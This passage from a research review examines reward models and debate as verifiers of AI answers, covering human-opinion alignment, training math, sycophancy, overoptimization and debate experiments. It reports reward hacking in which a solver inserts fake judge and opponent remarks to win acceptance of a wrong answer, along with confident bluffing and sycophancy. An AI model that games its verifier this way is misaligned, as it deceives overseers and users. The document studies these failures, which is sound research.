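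This resemblance is loose. A question about the worst thing calls for a negative word, so a network could distinguish more finely among negative words just by scoring how well each word answers the question, without modeling a biased person.

The second pattern is that common words scored higher than rare ones. People show a similar bias, the mere-exposure effect, liking things more the more often they have encountered them. Positive words are also more common in English, but after controlling for this, Christian and colleagues still found the effect in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect this human-like bias comes from the underlying language model, which has learned how common each word is, rather than from the raters.

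Christian and colleagues then compared the reward models with an independent record of human opinion, the website EloEverything, where visitors see two items drawn from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The site had 12,515 users, about 7,500 items and 1.8 million choices. They had the models score the same items as answers to a question about the greatest single thing, person or concept ever. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Agreement averaged 0.29 between a model and the website's users, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39 across models, and 0.55 between two models.

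Ignoring ties, two rankings put a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of item pairs in the same order. A typical model therefore agreed with the users on about 65% of pairs and with another model on about 78%, compared with 50% by chance, so the models have something in common that these users do not share.

The comparison probably understates how well the models track people. Visitors saw pictures, while the models had only words. The visitors were not a representative sample, and a few items were ranked from only six comparisons. We would need to know how closely two separate crowds agree to tell how far 0.29 falls short of what is possible.

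Some of the differences are too large to blame on noise. Users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. Users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, and the models ranked it 6,591st. Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses marked as rejected in training data. A reward model could learn from this to give the words themselves low scores. The raters who rejected those responses need not have objected to the words, so this would be the verifier's own error.

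### Whose opinions the scores match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked which people's opinions reward models match. She took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, scored each answer option with seven open reward models, and converted the scores to percentages to compare with the share of people who chose each option. She did the same with PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on chatbot conversations that includes details about those people. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the closest model scored 0.930 against all PRISM respondents together, and the furthest scored 0.732.

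These high figures come from a generous measure. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on a question with two answers, and a reward model gives both answers the same score. The model's similarity to the respondents is still about 0.83 on the measure Elle used for PRISM. A model can therefore get a high figure while scoring the answers almost equally on questions that divide people.

Elle's ranking of demographic groups is more informative, because being indifferent to every question does not obviously favor one group in all seven models. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were largely the same. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 (1 would mean the same order in every model). It was highest within the categories of income (0.91) and political party (0.83) and close to zero for US citizenship (0.05). The models best matched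 people from the American South and people with less formal education. Her experiments do not identify the cause of this similarity between models. Possible causes include pretraining on similar text and overlap between the sets of ratings.

She also tried to change whose opinions the scores matched by putting a short biography before the question, telling the model to answer as a member of a group, or adding a survey question with the group's answer. The effects were small, and most models matched a group better without the added text. These methods should have worked better if reward models simulate a rater and a description can change which rater they simulate. But the test is weak evidence against an internal rater, because the models were small, mostly dated from 2024 or earlier, and may not have been able to use such instructions at all.

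### Answers rewritten to exaggerate one feature

The studies so far compared verifiers with people in general. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of an answer separately: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it. Because rewriting can change other things as well, the model then rewrote each exaggerated answer to remove the exaggeration, and the study compared the two rewrites rather than comparing the first with the original. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, scored the same pairs, and three commercial language models were prompted to judge them.

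The models chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the presence of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and moderately positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models conflicted with the majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

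People and reward models were close on one feature that is not visible in the averages. They chose the list-formatted answer about equally often and conflicted on only 12.6% of pairs. Models chose lists 89.5% of the time overall. If people and reward models had each picked the list at about that rate but independently, they would have conflicted on about 19% of pairs. They therefore partly agreed on which pairs to choose the list in, as well as on how often to choose it.

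Flattery gave a different result. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it nearly as often, but they were poor at predicting which flattering answers people would prefer. They disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. The commercial language models chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time.

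Two features of the design probably make the disagreement look larger than it is. First, people could call the two versions tied, whereas a reward model gives each answer a number and hardly ever ties, and the scoring counted anything short of a majority for the exaggerated answer as a choice against it. Second, the people who judged the rewrites were not the people whose ratings had trained the models, so some of the disagreement is between two groups of people.

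Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data to see where the biases might have come from. When one response had a list and the other did not, the raters had picked the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Raters may have picked answers with jargon for some other reason, such as that people who know a subject tend to use its terms and also to get it right. When the rewriting exaggerated the jargon and kept the rest of the answer roughly the same, people liked it less than the training data would suggest, and the reward models still scored it higher. This is the behavior of a crude cue, since a verifier that predicted a reader's reaction would have predicted the reader's annoyance. (Further training on deliberately exaggerated examples reduced the average conflict with people to 32.5%.)

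### The same ratings on different base models

Some of a reward model's scoring tendencies may come from its base language model rather than from the ratings. The 2025 study compared two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. On the question about the greatest thing, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the one built on Llama to "freedom".

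Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was a general difference. They used the same ten reward models, 54 versions of the question, and a dictionary compiled by psychologists that separates agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), from communion words, which concern ties to other people ("friends", "relationships"). When the question asked for something good, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for something bad, the pattern reversed. The differences were of medium size by the usual statistical convention. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency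 words.

The language models already showed the same contrast before any reward training, in the probabilities they assigned to the words as answers. So did the versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. These results don't show whether the contrast would survive training on identical ratings, because the ten reward models came from several developers and had trained on different data.

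Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, one on a small Llama model and one on a small Gemma model, with the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed over the first few thousand training steps, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. A second source of data gave similar results at similar sizes. More data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove it. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

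Another developer's pair of reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, but the developer used a training method designed to preserve the original language model's abilities, and that method may also have preserved the model's opinions. The experiments cover two dimensions of value and one-word answers, so they don't show how much the base model affects the score of a long argument.

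When two networks trained on the same human choices disagree, at least one of them does not match the raters' opinion. Preference data contains few questions like "what is the greatest thing ever", so the networks' answers to this one may depend on their earlier training instead. A learned debate judge would have the same problem whenever debaters moved to a topic that nobody had rated. It would probably also have fewer ratings to learn from, since people take much longer to judge a debate than to compare two short answers.

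Human opinions also influence the base model, so a verifier that departs from its raters may be moving toward the opinions of the people who wrote its pretraining text. This is no improvement for a proposal meant to avoid human models, and it makes the human source harder to identify.

### People and models judging the same debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied debate, which none of the studies above involved. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people and language models judged debates from the same set. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only paid for exploratory research. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus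 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterward.

The five experiments with people produced 507 decisions, and the main result for a single judge rests on 92 of them. In those 92, people chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterward. The starting figure is below 50% because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the participants to hold a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Questioning a single consultant assigned to one side did not help. Of the 80 people who did this, 51.3% were right before and 48.8% after, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

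The language models judged the same debates without instructions about what to believe. In the table, $p$ is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the debate had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 people | 41.30% | 57.61% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
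| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 improved, the small open model Gemma-3-4B got much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4's drop was not statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The models began with far more right answers than people did, probably because the facts were in their training data, and debate cannot improve an answer that is already right. The results may therefore reflect this head start rather than a difference in how models and people respond to debate.

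The reported percentages can be converted back into counts. Of the 92 people, 38 started out right, and 4 of them switched to the wrong answer after the debate. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right one. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 190 verdicts. It started out right on 162 and abandoned 17 of those, and it corrected 5 of the 28 it had wrong. People and the model therefore gave up a right answer equally often, about 10% of the time, but people corrected 35% of their wrong answers and the model only 18%. If a judge with the model's two rates had started at 41.3%, as the people did, it would have finished at about 47%, gaining 6 points, whereas the model lost 6. The starting point therefore explains why the model's accuracy fell, but not why it corrected a smaller share of its mistakes. The model's correction rate is based on only five corrections, and the questions it got wrong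 at the start were probably the harder ones.

Carro and colleagues tried to remove the difference in starting points by telling the models what to believe. They gave half of the model judges a correct general belief about the topic and half a mistaken one, which brought overall starting accuracy close to 50%. Among people who held the mistaken belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after the debate. Among models instructed to hold it, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the changes within a group of people was statistically significant after correction. The instructions were also ambiguous, because the models were told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Still, the models did not behave alike, so at most some of them could substitute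 for a person with a mistaken belief.

Carro and colleagues put the human judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and took a vote in each group. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Letting people discuss a debate did not make them more accurate, as 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after.

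In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, the weighted vote was right 52.5% of the time before the debate and 55.3% after, not a significant change, and panels of seven did no better. When the copies had to reach a consensus, the share of right decisions fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. In panels of three without that requirement, judges in the minority who held the true view gave it up more often (25.8%) than those who held the false view (17.7%). But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges that used several models and different personas. The design varied the models and personas together, so it's unclear which of them helped.

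Voting works when judges make different mistakes, which cancel out. Copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes. A reward model inherently has this limitation because it predicts its raters' average rating and has no separate raters whose mistakes could cancel.

None of these models had trained on human verdicts on debates, so the results are weak evidence of what a reward model fitted to such verdicts would do. The models are closer to the frozen judge that Kenton and colleagues used to train debaters. Carro and colleagues also wrote their own statements, which no outside expert checked. The debaters and the commercial judges were close in ability, whereas debate is meant for judges who are much weaker than the debaters.

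### Which sense of a hidden human model the evidence supports

There is good evidence that reward models are hidden models of human judgment in the weakest of the three senses, that a verifier's scores carry information about human opinion beyond the truth. The best evidence is the list-formatting result. The two rewrites of an answer make roughly the same claims, but the reward models still predicted which version people would choose somewhat better than the overall rates would allow. The agreement with EloEverything's users, on questions that have no true answer, is further evidence. None of the studies computed how much of this information the scores carry, so the amount is unknown. It also varies by feature. For jargon and vagueness, a reward model's preference was a poor guide to what people liked.

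Support for the second sense, shared errors on new cases, is much weaker. The framing and word-frequency effects look like human biases but have simpler explanations, and the results on flattery show that a verifier can match people's overall rate of approval while doing little better than chance on individual cases. Carro and colleagues had people and models judge debates about the same statements with known answers, so they could have tested for shared errors. They reported how often each was right, but not whether people and models were wrong on the same statements.

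There is no direct evidence for the third sense, an internal rater, because all these studies examined scores rather than the computation that produced them. The indirect evidence points against one, at least in the small open models tested. These models rewarded jargon where readers did not, they hardly responded when Elle described a different rater, and two of them trained on the same ratings kept different values. A larger verifier trained on many more ratings might behave differently, since in Shapira and colleagues' ideal case the scores match the raters' choices, including their mistakes. The crude cues in current verifiers are therefore partly a sign of limited data and training, and developers are working to remove them.

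## What training against a verifier rewards

A verifier's tendency to score confident answers or jargon highly has little effect until someone trains a system against the verifier. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, and a short calculation shows when that also makes the system better at persuading people.

### The covariance condition

A system's policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer to a prompt. Call the policy before training the base policy, $\pi_0$. Developers usually train for a high average score $r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

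$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes, and has nothing to do with the rationality parameter in some versions of the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy that solves this problem is the base policy reweighted by the score:

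$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e^\beta$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$.

Now let $f(y)$ be any property of an answer. Its average under the trained policy is $\sum_y f(y)\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)} / Z(\beta)$. Differentiating with respect to $\beta$ by the quotient rule gives

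$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[f r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[f]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(f, r),$$

a result that Shapira and colleagues prove as a lemma. So more training raises the average of $f$ if the answers with higher scores also tend to have more of $f$, and lowers it if they tend to have less.

To apply this to persuasion, let $f$ be the chance that a person accepts an answer's claim, and consider only false claims. Reweighting affects them the same way it affects all answers, so people become more likely to accept the system's false claims only while the verifier's score and human acceptance are positively correlated among those claims. A verifier that scores truth above falsehood makes false claims rarer, but this doesn't affect how convincing the remaining ones are.

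The condition gives the sign and size of the effect, which the leak $I(V;H \mid T)$ does not. If the score carries no information about human opinion among false claims, the covariance is zero at every value of $\beta$, and reweighting does not make the false claims more convincing. If there is a leak, the covariance may be positive or negative. The covariance also depends on the current policy, so a measurement taken before training may not hold afterward.

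Real training only approximates this formula. It adjusts a network's parameters, and an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

### One speaker with a false claim

In the confidence example, truth adds two points to a claim's score and a confident tone adds one. Suppose a lone speaker has to argue for a false claim and, before training, sounds confident 1% of the time. People approve of its claim about 18% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of a confident tone by $e^\beta$, so the speaker sounds confident half the time at $\beta = 4.6$ and nearly always at $\beta = 10$, where 38% of people approve. The verifier gives truth and tone the same weights as people do, so its predicted approval also rises from 18% to 38%.

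Persuasion grows slowly at first because the covariance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of confident answers. Approval rises by about 0.2 percentage points per unit of $\beta$ at the start and by nearly 5 when half the answers are confident. A developer who checked early would find almost no change.

The change would not show up in overall accuracy either. If half the speakers have true claims and every speaker learns to sound confident, people approve 82% of true claims instead of 62%, but they reject only 62% of false claims instead of 82%. They are therefore right 72% of the time both before and after.

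In the table, the verifier changes but the people stay the same. "After" means that training has run until the speaker always uses whatever feature the verifier rewards. The ignored feature starts out as rare as confidence and is unrelated to it.

| What the verifier rewards besides truth | Approval the verifier predicts, before and after | Approval by people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, as much as people do (1 point) | 18%, 38% | 18%, 38% |
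| Confidence, three times as much (3 points) | 8%, 62% | 18%, 38% |
| A feature people ignore (1 point) | 18%, 38% | 18%, 18% |
| Nothing | 27%, 27% | 18%, 18% |

Training against a verifier that overweights confidence doesn't produce a more persuasive speaker than training against an accurate one, because the weight people themselves give to confidence limits how persuasive a speaker can be. But it reaches the same persuasiveness with a third of the optimization, and the verifier predicts 62% approval when the true figure is 38%.

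In the third row, the speaker has learned an exploit that works only on the verifier. The verifier's scores are the same as in the first row, so a developer can't tell from the training scores whether the speaker has learned to persuade people or only to exploit the verifier.

The ignored feature is harmless to people only if it is unrelated to anything they respond to. Suppose the feature is jargon, and 80% of the base policy's answers with jargon also sound confident. Training for jargon then also makes answers sound confident more often, and approval by people rises to 34%. If people dislike the feature, as readers in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues disliked exaggerated jargon, the covariance can be negative, and training then makes the speaker less persuasive.

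There is some evidence about which row real verifiers belong in. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues took pairs of identical answers and added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy and a low one (0 to 3) to the other. A reward model consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. Leng and colleagues also found that two language models stated high confidence more often after further training on preferences. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) similarly found that base models favored hedged expressions, while models trained with human feedback favored confident ones.

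These results rule out the last row for confidence, at least for the verifier that Leng and colleagues tested. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed errors more often in assertive texts, which suggests that the human side of the covariance is positive too. But a number typed after an answer differs from an assertive tone, and none of these studies measured both the verifier's scores and human acceptance on the same false claims.

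Assigning the speaker a falsehood is a deliberately hard case. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that making a consultant defend an answer it would not endorse can make single-speaker training look weaker than it is. A speaker free to choose would learn to pick true claims, since truth is worth two points, but it would still sound confident whenever it was wrong.

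### Agreement with a mistaken user

The same algebra describes sycophancy, where researchers have tested its predictions. Shapira and colleagues let $f$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. They show that training increases agreement exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. With weak optimization, the condition is simply that agreeing answers have a higher average score. In the ideal case, this reward gap has the same sign as the raters' average log-odds.

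Strong optimization can reverse the result, because the exponential gives great weight to rare, very high scores. Shapira and colleagues give a general example, which we can illustrate with numbers. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 5. Corrections average 0.5, so light training increases agreement. But once $\beta$ passes about 0.3, the high-scoring corrections gain enough weight to push agreement below its original level. If half the base policy's answers agreed with the user, only 15% would at $\beta = 1$.

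To see how often real reward models favor agreement, they added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to go along with the mistake and 64 with instructions to correct it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers written to agree scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure.

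They then tested whether this gap predicted the effect of optimization. They used best-of-$N$ selection, in which a system generates $N$ answers and returns the highest-scoring one. On prompts where the reward model favored agreement, the share of sycophantic answers rose with $N$, and on the other prompts it fell. They had measured the gap on answers from a different model, so the prediction carried over between models.

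A model fully trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor over the whole set of prompts. The sign of the gap alone cannot explain this, because the gap favored correction on most prompts. Perhaps the increases in sycophancy were larger than the decreases, or the effects of training on other prompts carried over to these.

Sycophancy is narrower than persuasion, because an answer that repeats a user's mistake will probably please that user without having to convince anyone of something new. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that any systematic shift in raters' judgments can pass through the reward model to the trained system, but adds that the size of this effect in real systems has not been measured.

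### A penalty on the unwanted feature

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, they find the one closest to the fully trained policy. Developers could obtain it by ordinary training with a corrected score $r - \lambda f$ on prompts that contain a false belief, where

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\text{average of } e^{\beta r} \text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r} \text{ over corrections}}\right\}.$$

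In the confidence example, with $f$ now marking a confident tone, the ratio is $e^\beta$, so $\lambda = 1$. The penalty cancels the point that confidence adds to a false claim. The speaker again sounds confident once in 100 times, and people's approval of its false claims returns to 18%.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. They cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. The penalty requires knowing which prompts contain a false belief, which is hard when developers don't know the truth. It also requires a detector of agreement, and a system trained against that detector may learn forms of agreement it misses, such as selective framing.

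Penalizing one feature can also push a system toward another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against an open reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, the same training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. A developer who removes a harmless bias toward long answers could therefore end up training the kind of confidence that misleads people.

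Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the pressure to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The developer has to examine the system's answers after training. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported the evidence needed to tell the two apart. This fits the covariance condition, which depends on how scores and human reactions vary together under the trained policy.

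### Where the verifier and people part ways

If a verifier imitates people imperfectly, a model trained hard against it should eventually stop pleasing them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller verifiers on those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller verifiers and tracked the scores the gold model gave.

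The gold score first rose and then fell. It followed $d(c_1 - c_2 d)$ under best-of-$n$ selection and $d(c_1 - c_2 \log d)$ under reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy and the constants depend on the method, the verifier's size and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000. Larger verifiers, and those trained on more data, gave higher gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

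The covariance condition implies that the gold score peaks when its covariance with the verifier's score falls to zero. Beyond the peak, answers that the verifier scores higher tend to have lower gold scores, which stand in for people's judgments. The system is then reward hacking, meaning that it raises the verifier's score without improving, or while worsening, what that score was meant to measure. This divergence could limit how much human-directed persuasion a system learns from a flawed verifier. But the gold score measures overall quality, and people's acceptance of false claims could keep rising after their overall approval has peaked.

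*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted those methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe with a formula. In their theoretical model, the gain over the base policy is at most

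$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

standard deviations of the gold score, where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Data therefore helps very slowly. If $p = 1$ and $K$ is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. In experiments over that range, with verifiers of up to 4 billion parameters, the peak gold score did grow roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, though plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest verifier.

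It is doubtful that this ceiling limits persuasion. The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of all others, so a rating of one answer gives no information about an answer that nobody has compared. But a verifier that has learned the value of a feature like confidence from some answers can apply it to all the others. The experiments also used a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

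### Two debaters

In debate, a speaker defending a false claim faces an opponent defending the true one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a formal account of debate games, suggests treating the judge as a parameter of the game rather than a player. This suits a frozen verifier well, because its scoring does not change as the debaters learn.

Suppose the judge scores each side as in the confidence example and picks a winner with a probability that depends on the difference, by the Bradley–Terry formula. The honest side starts two points ahead because its claim is true, and each side gains a point by sounding confident. The honest side then wins with these probabilities:

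| | Dishonest side plain | Dishonest side confident |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side plain | 88% | 73% |
| Honest side confident | 95% | 88% |

Each side does best by sounding confident, whatever the other does. Doing so raises the dishonest side's chance of winning from 12% to 27% against a plain opponent, and from 5% to 12% against a confident one. Training should therefore make both sides confident, and the honest side then wins 88% of the time, the same as if both were plain.

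The opponent has restored the original verdict, but both debaters have learned to sound confident. If the dishonest debater later makes its false claim to a person with no opponent present, 38% of people approve instead of 18%, the same as after single-speaker training. With an opponent, sounding confident gains at most 15 percentage points instead of 20, so the reward is smaller but still positive.

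Irving and colleagues conjectured that when neither debater can do better by changing its own strategy, both would try to tell the truth "in the most convincing manner possible". They wanted an honest system that argues convincingly. But the verifier gives the same point for a confident tone whether the claim is true or false.

The result that debate restores the verdict depends on two assumptions. The first is that the scores are additive, so confidence is worth the same to both sides. Suppose instead that a confident tone also distracts the judge from the weak point in a false claim, so it is worth two points to the dishonest side and one to the honest side. Both sides still do best to sound confident, but the honest side's lead shrinks from two points to one, and it wins 73% of the time instead of 88%. If confidence is worth three points to the dishonest side, each side wins half the time.

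Additivity can also fail in debate's favor, because a real opponent can answer the other side as well as make its own points. It can reply, for example, that the other side sounds certain but has given no source. If the judge then takes off more points than the confident falsehood gained, the dishonest debater does better to speak plainly, and training against the judge no longer teaches it to bluff. This is probably the best argument that debate limits persuasion as well as correcting verdicts, but it applies only to tricks that the opponent can point out and that the judge then marks down. A debater might also learn to bluff only where a reply would be difficult, and a person listening to it without an opponent present would hear no reply.

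The calculation also assumes that both sides have equal access to the feature. An honest debater who is unsure may not be able to sound confident without misleading the judge, while a dishonest one can invent a vivid detail. Each one-point feature that only the dishonest side can use cuts the honest side's lead by one point, so the honest side wins 73% of debates with one such feature, 50% with two and 27% with three. Using the same model for both debaters doesn't guarantee equal access, because the roles differ. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of their critic's replies because it otherwise won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text.

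Hearing both sides doesn't always improve a judge's verdict. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they found no detectable difference in its final accuracy between reading a debate and hearing a single consultant. With the consultant, it abandoned a right answer in 11.5% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 3.7%. No one had trained these debaters against the judge, so the result doesn't test the calculation directly.

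Even verdicts that are right 88% of the time may not be good enough for training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat debate as a learning problem and prove that a small number of mistaken verdicts can lead to a large error in what the system learns. They note that most earlier theory analyzed the game between the debaters for a known judge and ignored what a system learns from the verdicts.

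## Experiments that train speakers and debaters against a model judge

In the two-debater calculation, which used an invented judge, both sides learned to sound confident even though the honest side kept winning. Several research groups have since used real language models as judges, either training debaters against them or selecting the arguments they scored highest, and the transcripts show which habits win. All the debate experiments used a model as the judge, and only one of these judges had been trained on human verdicts about debates.

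### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues trained the same starting model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three ways on competition-style mathematics problems. In single-speaker training, a solver writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct. In debate, the same network also plays a critic, which reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge decides. The critic's reward is one minus the solver's. In the third method, a program compares the solver's answer with the known one, which gives a rough ceiling for the other two. The judge doesn't see either player's private reasoning, and the players don't see each other's.

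The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model. Kenton and colleagues did not train it on verdicts about debates, and no people rated the solutions or critiques. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that and soon surpassed the judge, as the researchers intended.

| What sets the solver's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
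|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the single speaker and the ceiling. The gain is only two percentage points, and the ceiling comes from one run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

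After the peak, the single speaker's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas under debate accuracy stayed close to its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient to track how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. It is 1 when they always match and 0 when the verdicts carry no information about the truth. In the transit example, where the check passes 90% of good designs, the coefficient is 0.70 if 20% of bad designs pass, 0.44 if half pass and 0 if 90% pass. The coefficient declined steadily in single-speaker training but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

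The judge's replies also changed, although its weights did not. Over single-speaker training, the replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often just repeating the solver's steps. The judge had instructions throughout to ignore persuasive language. In debate, it kept working through the solution and the critique step by step.

### What the solver and the critic learned to write

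The single speaker learned to use authoritative language, rely on mathematical shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also learned to insert passages written as if by the judge or an opponent. These passages appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete and in nearly all by 60%.

In one late example, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order to a pile during the day, and a secretary types them from the top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the problem is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver answered 128, since each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not still be in the pile. It wrongly assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. The secretary may already have typed it, or may receive it after typing some of the others, so if $k$ of the first seven letters remain there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9. The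 correct count is $\sum_k \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$. The solver then added remarks in which a judge and an opponent both find its logic sound, and the real judge accepted 128.

In debate the solver did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had actually skipped, and also to quibble over wording, such as whether a number had to be real. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but they sometimes won a few, which still raised the critic's reward because the reward is the average vote.

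Critics trained with different instructions ended up behaving the same way. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and treat misleading the judge as a failure, and another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solver. The reward also overrode bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, it did so at first but ended up solving the problems properly, because that was an easier way to win.

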